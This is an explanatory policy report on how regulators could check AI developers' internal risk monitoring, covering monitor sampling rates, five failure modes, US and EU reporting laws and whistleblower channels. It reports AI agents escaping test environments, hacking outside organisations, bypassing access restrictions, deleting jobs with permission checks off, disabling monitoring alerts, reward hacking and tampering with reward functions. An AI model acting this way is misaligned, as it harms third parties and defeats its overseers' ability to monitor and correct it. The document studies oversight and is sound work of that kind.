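# How regulators could verify AI developers' internal risk monitoring without observing it directly

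## What internal risk monitoring does and how it can fail unseen

Internal risk monitoring is the system an AI developer uses to detect, assess and record problems with its own technology. These problems include customers misusing a model, signs that a model has gained a dangerous ability, and incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts seriously outside what anyone authorised. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, publish only part of how they do this. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Each company supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

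Regulators rely heavily on this monitoring. An agency that wants to know how often AI agents break rules inside a company usually has only the company's own answer, and the quality of that answer depends on a monitoring system the agency cannot see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) acknowledges that the outside world has no view into AI laboratories.

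### What developers watch

Customer misuse produces the largest numbers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. That total is a poor measure of danger, because the company also acts against accounts that breach its terms of service or regional restrictions. The serious cases are fewer and harder to spot. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and assigns designators to the actors behind such abuse, as security firms do with hacking groups. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes one pattern. An attacker takes over a customer's account, or the key that lets the customer's software call the model, and uses the model to attack that customer's own systems. Each request can look harmless on its own, and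 Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time.

Developers also monitor the AI agents they use internally. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and using software. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and others in which it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

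Third, internal risk monitoring covers dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed a marked jump in offensive hacking ability, and Anthropic kept the model from general release, according to the same commentary. The tests themselves also need monitoring, because a model can do damage while being tested. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

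### From record to report

The monitoring process has six steps: collecting records, automated screening, human review, escalation, response and reporting outside the company. The fullest public description of one such system is section 2.23 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the company's internal use of its own models. The section distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines records after the event, from blocking interventions, which stop an action before it takes effect.

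Internal risk monitoring works from transcripts, which contain the prompt, the model's output, the commands it ran and often its written-out reasoning. Someone has to decide which transcripts the company logs and how long it keeps them, and every later step can use only what was kept.

Automated screening comes next, since no staff could read everything. Anthropic runs two offline monitors over internal traffic, and both are themselves Claude models that read other Claude models' work. They do not read all of it. The commentary sets out the shares:

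| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written-out reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with written-out reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

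An exchange in the 0.2% stream has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. Anthropic applies the low rates to traffic it considers less likely to matter, which is a sensible use of a limited budget if the company is right about where trouble will occur.

A further automated stage filters out false alarms, leaving about 50 cases a week for review by researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems. A reviewer who thinks a case is real escalates it to someone with the authority to act.

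The response depends on the problem. A developer may ban a customer or discard part of a model's training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026 after staff saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training score without doing the task. It also describes a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, which Anthropic built after the July incidents to watch for models probing or escaping a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

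Anthropic lists other blocking controls in section 2.23: protection of model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), sandboxes (isolated computing environments), review of proposed code changes, and classifiers that can halt an agent in internal use. These controls produce their own records, so refused actions also serve as evidence for the monitoring.

Reporting means telling people outside the company about a case. Anthropic briefed the White House about the unintended actions it disclosed in October, notified each government agency involved and published an account that did not name the organisations. The law requires some such reports, but developers decide much of what the public learns. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with revealing a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

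### Why regulators cannot simply watch

A government could in principle ask for a live feed of a developer's internal risk monitoring. There are several obstacles to this, some weaker than others.

The records are mostly other people's conversations. Some business customers use Claude on terms under which Anthropic keeps none of their data. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. According to the commentary, this is likely to cause friction. Customers who object to it would presumably object more to a government agency reading their data. The dispute also limits later audits, because auditors cannot check transcripts that the developer never kept.

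Trade secrets are the next obstacle. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that details of a developer's internal model use can expose proprietary working methods, and that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release. The paper also warns that a precise account of a safeguard makes it easier to evade, including for a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. For this reason, in August Anthropic described simple ways to disable its monitoring only in the unredacted version of the report, to keep them out of search engines and the text on which future models train.

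Charnock and colleagues think most of these risks are manageable if the public gets summaries and trusted third parties or regulators get the details through secure channels. That seems right for documents, but it is harder for raw records because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one transcript a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million.

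Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that checking a model's behaviour and abilities requires AI safety specialists, who are scarce, and that a regulator would have to compete for them with the companies it oversees. But they argue that ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work of checking logging, access controls and monitoring. So the shortage is a stronger argument against having government inspectors re-judge every suspicious transcript than against having them examine whether the monitoring system works. Gomez and colleagues add that deeper access to technical information gives better assurance in such an examination but also raises the risk of a leak.

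### Five ways monitoring can fail

If regulators cannot observe the activity directly, they have to find out how well the developer monitors it. That monitoring can fail in five ways.

A **coverage gap** is activity that goes unmonitored. The commentary describes a case from the August report. An Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

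The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who supplied human feedback on Claude used it without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags, so no case could reach a reviewer. Anthropic later ran a different classifier over the transcripts it had retained. Excluding authorised testing, this classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them. How reassuring that is depends on how well the second classifier detected misuse, which is the issue in the next failure.

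A **missed detection** occurs when monitoring examines an activity but does not flag it. Anthropic's checks on its training tasks are an example. Models practise on tasks that an automatic scorer grades, and a badly built task can reward cheating. During an overhaul in spring 2026, the company flagged over 10% of the tasks then in use for various faults. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks still miss some flawed tasks.

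A **dropped alarm** is a flag that nobody investigated or acted on. In the same checks on training tasks, human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The spring backlog shows how pressure on reviewers builds. Each flagged task needed a human decision, and staff were creating tasks faster than the system could vet them.

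A **missing report** is an incident that the developer knows about but reports late, in part or not at all. From outside, it looks the same as a coverage gap. Anthropic's July disclosure covered three break-ins, and the office of Representative Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, pressed the company on whether it could affirm that there were no others. The company's search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff came across a fourth break-in, dating from January, while assembling material for METR. The July disclosure was therefore incomplete because of a coverage gap, and by Anthropic's account the company had hidden nothing. Mowshowitz's praise of the August report is likewise conditional on the company not silently leaving out the worst incidents.

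A **falsified record** is evidence altered, deleted or invented by a person or an AI system. An employee might soften a case file before an audit, or an agent with access to the right servers might erase its own traces. An Anthropic experiment gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that were open to cheating, then put it through simulated scenarios. The model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Several of the company's released models went through the same cybersecurity simulations and did not misbehave to the same degree, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs.

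Monitoring can have coverage gaps and miss incidents even when a developer acts in good faith. The developer can answer every question truthfully and still be wrong, because it does not know what its monitoring missed. Anthropic's own cases came to light by accident. The deleted jobs were obvious, and the company began the review that found the July break-ins only after its competitor OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. To the argument that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, Mowshowitz replies, "are you sure you would notice?" His question is fair, but the cases don't show how often the monitoring fails, because they include only failures that surfaced,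 at a company that publishes a lot, and incidents that monitoring catches early attract less attention.

Any outside check, from a legal reporting duty to a cryptographic proof about what a computer ran, can be judged by which of these five failures it would expose.

### Twelve reports from two different companies

Suppose two developers each report 12 incidents in a year. The first actually had 40. Its monitoring covers 80% of activity, so if incidents are spread evenly, 32 of the 40 occur in the monitored activity. The monitoring flags half of those, or 16. Staff properly escalate 75% of the flagged incidents, and the company reports all 12. The second developer had only 12 incidents, and its monitoring caught all of them.

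| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 40 | 12 |
| Within monitored activity | 32 | 12 |
| Flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Escalated and reported | 12 | 12 |

Neither company has lied, but the first developer has lost 28 incidents: eight to the coverage gap, 16 to missed detections and four to dropped alarms.

Two of the quantities here have names. Coverage is the share of activity that the monitoring examines, 80% for the first developer. Recall is the share of true incidents in the monitored activity that the monitoring flags, here 16 out of 32, or 50%. With honest reporting, the relation is

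reported incidents = true incidents × coverage × recall × share of flagged incidents escalated

or, for the first developer, 40 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 12. A regulator who receives only the left-hand side has one number and four unknowns. A developer that withholds known incidents adds a fifth.

Assuming that incidents are spread evenly is generous. If half of the first developer's incidents happened in the 20% of activity it does not monitor, only 20 would be in the monitored portion, and it would report seven or eight while still claiming 80% coverage. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic. According to the commentary, the hacking incidents that led the company to raise its risk rating in August occurred on the kind of traffic sampled at 0.2%. A coverage figure is of little use to a regulator who does not know what the unmonitored activity contains.

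The count also misleads over time. If the first developer extended its monitoring to all activity and raised its recall to 80%, while the number of incidents stayed at 40, it would report 24. A regulator who treated the count as a measure of danger would conclude that the company had become twice as dangerous, and might penalise it for improving. A competitor that let its monitoring decay would seem to be getting safer. To distinguish changes in danger from changes in monitoring, the regulator needs evidence about coverage, recall or escalation from a source other than the count.

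## What developers must report and what regulators can demand

Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, summarise their own risk assessments and notify an agency when something goes badly wrong. To check these disclosures, an official needs some power to demand the underlying records, examine the model or question staff. As of December 2026, California's AI statute requires many disclosures but gives the state almost no means of checking them. The European Union formally has the power both to require disclosures and to check them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

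### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model used internally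 will get around oversight.

A company decides what to commit to in its framework, but it violates the law if it breaks those commitments. The framework is therefore the closest thing in SB 53 to an enforceable monitoring standard, though the company can lower that standard if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Developers must send two kinds of document to the state's Office of Emergency Services. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The summary only has to cover assessments the developer has made, so it may contain little if the developer has done little assessment.

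The other is the critical safety incident report, which covers four kinds of incident. Three require harm that has already happened: death or injury following the theft or alteration of model weights, death or injury following loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

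A developer must report a qualifying incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether internal use was involved. A single paragraph could meet these requirements. Developers and members of the public can file reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center page.

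The office must review what developers send, but the statute gives it no power to inspect logs, interview employees or run its own tests. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, though the law contains no procedure for the office to request it. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office's first annual summary, which will be anonymised and aggregated, is due from 1 January 2027, and until then there is no official public count of the reports California has received.

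Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a company counts as large. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires a company only to describe its approach to using third parties. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, other late changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million and removing internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

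### What the Hugging Face attack revealed about the law

SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards this gap as a mistake. The attack is among the clearest documented cases of AI acting outside its authorisation, but it caused no reported deaths or injuries, and the statute's other thresholds are very high. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

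The deception category is harder to apply. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Whether that was reportable depends on whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" and on how much their behaviour raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI would make both judgements first. If a developer concludes that an event does not qualify, it files nothing, so the state has no report to dispute.

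Another problem is that California's 15 days for reporting run from discovery, so a company with worse monitoring gets a later deadline. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August. If that break-in had met the definition, a report filed seven months after it happened would have been on time.

California relied on older laws to seek more than OpenAI had volunteered. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes in its caption and does not cite SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The attorney general had already issued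 subpoenas. According to the state, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. It also allegedly admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about the full set of incidents.

OpenAI denies being obstructive. Its spokesperson told Boone that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A court has yet to decide who is right. But the case does establish that California can demand records from a developer, through a general investigative power that officials use after something has gone wrong. Four months after the attack, the state had used that power to obtain a total but, by its own account, little of the information behind it.

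### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes much of its wording from California's SB 53, including the computing and revenue thresholds and the four kinds of critical safety incident. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from SB 53 in several ways that matter for monitoring.

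A developer has 72 hours to report an incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. A developer therefore cannot postpone the deadline by leaving an investigation unfinished.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and developers will pay its running costs. The office must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas California lets the developer specify one. The office also gets copies of incident reports that a developer files under an equivalent federal rule. California can accept such a rule as a substitute for its own, but its statute doesn't require that the state receive copies.

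The office can also write regulations, including extra reporting requirements such as information about what followed an incident. This may turn out to be the most useful provision in either state's law because it would let the office ask about the monitoring, such as what share of agent activity the company examines, how it picks its samples, and how many flags are awaiting human review. The office would still be relying on the company's own statements. The Department of Financial Services examines the banks it supervises, but the RAISE Act creates no comparable examination of AI developers, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

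Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest model-level duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

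Serious incidents under the Act include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious harm to property or the environment. There is no billion-dollar floor. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into a timetable for companies that sign it:

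| Type of serious incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should include a root cause analysis and relevant patterns from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. Under the Code, signatories should also look for incidents, for instance by checking media reports and research papers and by giving users a way to report them. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance with the Act by other means.

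The five-day category may not apply to the Hugging Face attack, though it seems to fit that kind of event, because the Act's duties attach to models placed on the EU market and the attack involved experimental ones. A developer's riskiest internal work may happen on models it has not yet released or will never release.

The EU differs most from the American states in what officials can do after a report arrives. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with independent experts if it chooses. The office can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover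 or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

A regulator could request documents to obtain many of the inputs to the formula in the previous section: coverage, sampling rates, and the number of flags closed without review. The power to evaluate models is of limited use for checking internal risk monitoring. An official who runs biological-weapons tests on a model can compare the results with the developer's own, and so find a dangerous capability that the developer missed, but testing the model would not show whether the company logs what its employees' agents do.

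These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Under the Act, the Commission must protect confidential material and does not have to announce each information request, so outsiders may not learn of early uses unless a formal decision or a fine follows.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal equivalent. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (the SpaceX business that makes the Grok models) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they do not hack into systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent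 external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all three.

The two-page document had no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

| Due by | What each company is to do |
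|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team; engage an outside auditor; publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls; try to convene a board committee that reviews compliance |

The last item is an intention, as each company "will aim to have" the committee meet, according to the White House wording Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had checked any of its logs.

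The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Even so, it covers something more useful than the state laws do. SB 53 covers whether a developer has reported its worst incidents, while the second and third layers of the Accord cover whether the monitoring detects problems and whether staff act on them. But in Mascellino's description the reports go to the company's own board, and how independent the auditor will be is undecided. A public promise can still acquire some legal force, since California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company made misleading statements about its safeguards. A company that announces a working audit programme and does not have one might face a similar claim.

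Bills in Congress would make outside review compulsory, but none has become law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one in September 2025 that would require developers to put advanced systems through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

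Set side by side, the instruments look like this:

| Instrument | What reaches the government | Power to test it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Incident reports in 15 days; internal-use summaries, normally quarterly | None in the statute; the attorney general can subpoena records |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports in 72 hours; quarterly summaries; more if the office makes rules | None in the statute |
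| EU AI Act and Code | Serious-incident reports, with initial deadlines of 2 to 15 days under the Code | Document requests and model evaluations |
| White House Accord | No required reports | None; the company hires an auditor |

### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

A developer can only report incidents it knows about. If the law penalises late reports of known incidents but not failures to detect incidents, a developer is legally safest when it detects fewer of them. Each new monitor may reveal events that the developer must classify, disclose and defend.

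A small calculation shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose an incident has occurred that nobody at the company has noticed. If the company looks and finds it, reporting it costs an amount R in legal fees, bad publicity and lost customers. If the company does not look, there is a chance q that an outsider exposes the incident anyway. In that case it pays R plus a penalty F for having failed to monitor. Looking is cheaper when

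R < q × (R + F)

If R is $1 million and q is 5%, searching pays only if the penalty F exceeds $19 million. Under SB 53, F is zero for an incident the company never discovered, unless failing to search also broke the company's own framework, in which case F is at most $1 million per violation. The calculation leaves out the cost of the search, which strengthens the incentive not to search, and the company's own interest in catching a problem before it grows, which weakens it. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts in the summer of 2026 without facing a penalty of this size, so reputation and safety concerns must also matter.

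The OpenAI case suggests that developers face legal risk both from what their monitoring finds and from what it misses. The attorney general's complaint used the company's own figure of 80 losses of control, which may make other developers reluctant to keep such counts. But the complaint also faults OpenAI for missing warning signs and for learning of the attack from its victim.

One remedy is to make monitoring a duty in its own right, which raises F. The EU comes closest: it requires companies to keep track of serious incidents and, under the Code, expects them to search for such incidents. SB 53 imposes the duty indirectly, through the framework. But with any such duty, someone has to judge whether the monitoring was good enough, and a regulator that cannot examine it will usually find out only after a visible failure.

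Another remedy is to protect companies that report quickly, which lowers R. The Federal Aviation Administration has long done this for pilots, generally waiving penalties when they report an inadvertent violation within ten days. If prompt disclosure cut the cost of reporting from $1 million to $100,000, while a company caught by an outsider still paid the full amount, the penalty needed in the example would fall from $19 million to $1 million, which is within the range American states already use. The protection has to exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, or companies could break rules knowing that a prompt report would spare them the penalty. It also cannot stop bad publicity or lawsuits by victims. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such protection for incident reports, but both let a developer amend a report later, which makes it easier to file early with incomplete facts.

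The third remedy is penalties for false statements. Both state laws include them, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. These penalties do little about a company that avoids looking for incidents, because it can truthfully say "we know of no critical safety incidents." They would do more if regulators asked for specific claims that an employee or auditor could disprove, such as that the company's monitors read all output from internal coding agents. New York's rulemaking power would allow the office to demand such claims.

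### Reporting duties against the five failures

The developer in the earlier example had 40 incidents and honestly reported the 12 it knew about. If the law required it to report all known incidents, it would still report only 12. Under SB 53's definition it might well report none, because the 12 incidents may not have caused any deaths.

Reporting duties make it a violation for a developer to stay silent about a qualifying incident, which gives an attorney general something to enforce once the facts emerge. But an agency that receives no report cannot tell whether there was no incident or the developer concealed one. The facts have to come from another source, such as an employee using the whistleblower provisions in California's law, a victim or a subpoena.

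Whether an alarm that nobody acted on starts the reporting deadline depends on each law's wording. A flag that sat unread in a queue probably does not count as a discovery under California's law. In New York, an official could argue that the developer had already learned enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and that its 72 hours had therefore started. The official would need the queue's records to support that argument, but the RAISE Act does not give the office the power to collect them.

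Reporting rules and regulators' powers mostly fail to reveal coverage gaps and missed detections. A developer that did not monitor some activity, or monitored it and detected nothing, has nothing to report and breaks no reporting rule. If the developer is candid, its framework or internal-use summary might reveal that some traffic goes unmonitored, and a European document request could compel it to disclose the exact share. Recall, the share of incidents that monitoring catches, is harder to determine because a company's files do not contain the number of incidents its monitoring missed. The AI Office's model evaluations could reveal one kind of missed detection, a dangerous capability that the developer's own tests failed to find.

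A regulator that only reads what the company sends would not detect a falsified record. Bans on false statements and Europe's fines for misleading information increase the penalties for companies that are caught, but an official who compared a forged summary with the forged log behind it would find that they agree.

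## Whistleblower channels

Whistleblowers are insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a senior manager, a regulator or sometimes a journalist. An employee who saw a colleague alter a log, for example, knows something a regulator could not learn by comparing the log with the company's summary. If a regulator has no power to inspect, whistleblowers may be its only source of internal evidence that the developer did not select. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, named whistleblower protection as a key instrument for making AI development more transparent.

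An engineer who maintains the queue of flagged transcripts at a large AI developer might notice, two weeks before a product launch, that someone has closed 300 flags in one afternoon without leaving notes. She has not read the transcripts, and she does not know whether someone closed the flags without review or another team reviewed them somewhere she cannot see.

### What she may report in California

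California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to keep the commitments in their published frameworks, so a framework's wording affects how much staff can safely disclose. An employee might learn, for example, that 300 monitoring flags were closed without human review. If the framework promises that a person will review every flag, the closures break that commitment. If it promises only "appropriate monitoring", she probably has no violation to report.

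SB 53 added protection for reporting dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, finds this definition unclear. A broad reading includes anyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading includes only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide between them, and until then employees covered only by the broad reading cannot be sure they are protected.

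The danger must also be very large, because it has to result from a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. LawAI notes that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents qualifies. A cyberattack directed by a human does not qualify at any scale. The whistleblower needs only reasonable cause for her belief, so she would not lose the protection over an honest mistake, but she would still have to infer the danger of a mass-casualty event from 300 unread flags.

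Contractors have less protection than employees under SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections among the changes to the bill, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The omission matters because developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. The law also doesn't protect outside evaluators who report a danger or help a state investigation. LawAI notes that New York's older, general whistleblower law is broader, covering contractors as well as reports of lawful conduct that poses a significant danger to even one person.

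### Where the report goes, and who learns her name

A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must send the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in the report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a workplace notice or by writing to them each year.

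The engineer might reasonably hesitate to use the channel. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process without defining the word, so reports could go to the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. Anyone who reports in good faith can use the channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter test. Someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. SB 53 also does not forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter. If only four people can see when flags are closed, the company could narrow the source of a report about the 300 closures to those four.

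She can instead report outside the company. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the attorney general or a federal authority, and they can use the attorney general's telephone hotline. SB 53 does not list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, though the general statute would let her report a violation of law to it. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress and notes that neither law explicitly protects disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent. The hotline statute requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, so LawAI slightly overstates the problem when it criticises the outside routes for lacking any requirement of anonymity or confidentiality. However, she would have no assurance of confidentiality after that review.

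### How officials could test it

Investigators can do much more with a report that "someone closed 300 flags in this queue on 14 March" than with one that "safety is being ignored", because they can ask for the closure times, the account responsible and the transcripts. If a subpoena named the queue and date, the company would find it harder to respond with blog posts and redacted messages, as California says OpenAI did. If the whistleblower had kept a copy of the record, investigators could use it to detect later alterations.

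Insiders can also show what managers knew. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a suit against OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Technical records can establish that monitoring was weak, but showing that executives knew usually takes messages or witnesses.

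The attorney general's office needs someone who can understand a whistleblower's report, and according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, it announced that it was hiring an AI expert. Even with that expertise, the office may be unable to act on an accurate report if the conduct is lawful. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course. California may therefore protect an engineer who reports a lawful danger but have no means of reducing that danger.

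### If the company retaliates

If an employer dismisses a whistleblower, she would have to show in court that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard for the employer helps her because companies rarely write down that they are punishing a whistleblower.

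A whistleblower who sues can ask for an injunction while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court can award attorney's fees. The state's penalty is small. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Damages in a private lawsuit are the more serious deterrent, but the employee has to bring the case.

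### The European route

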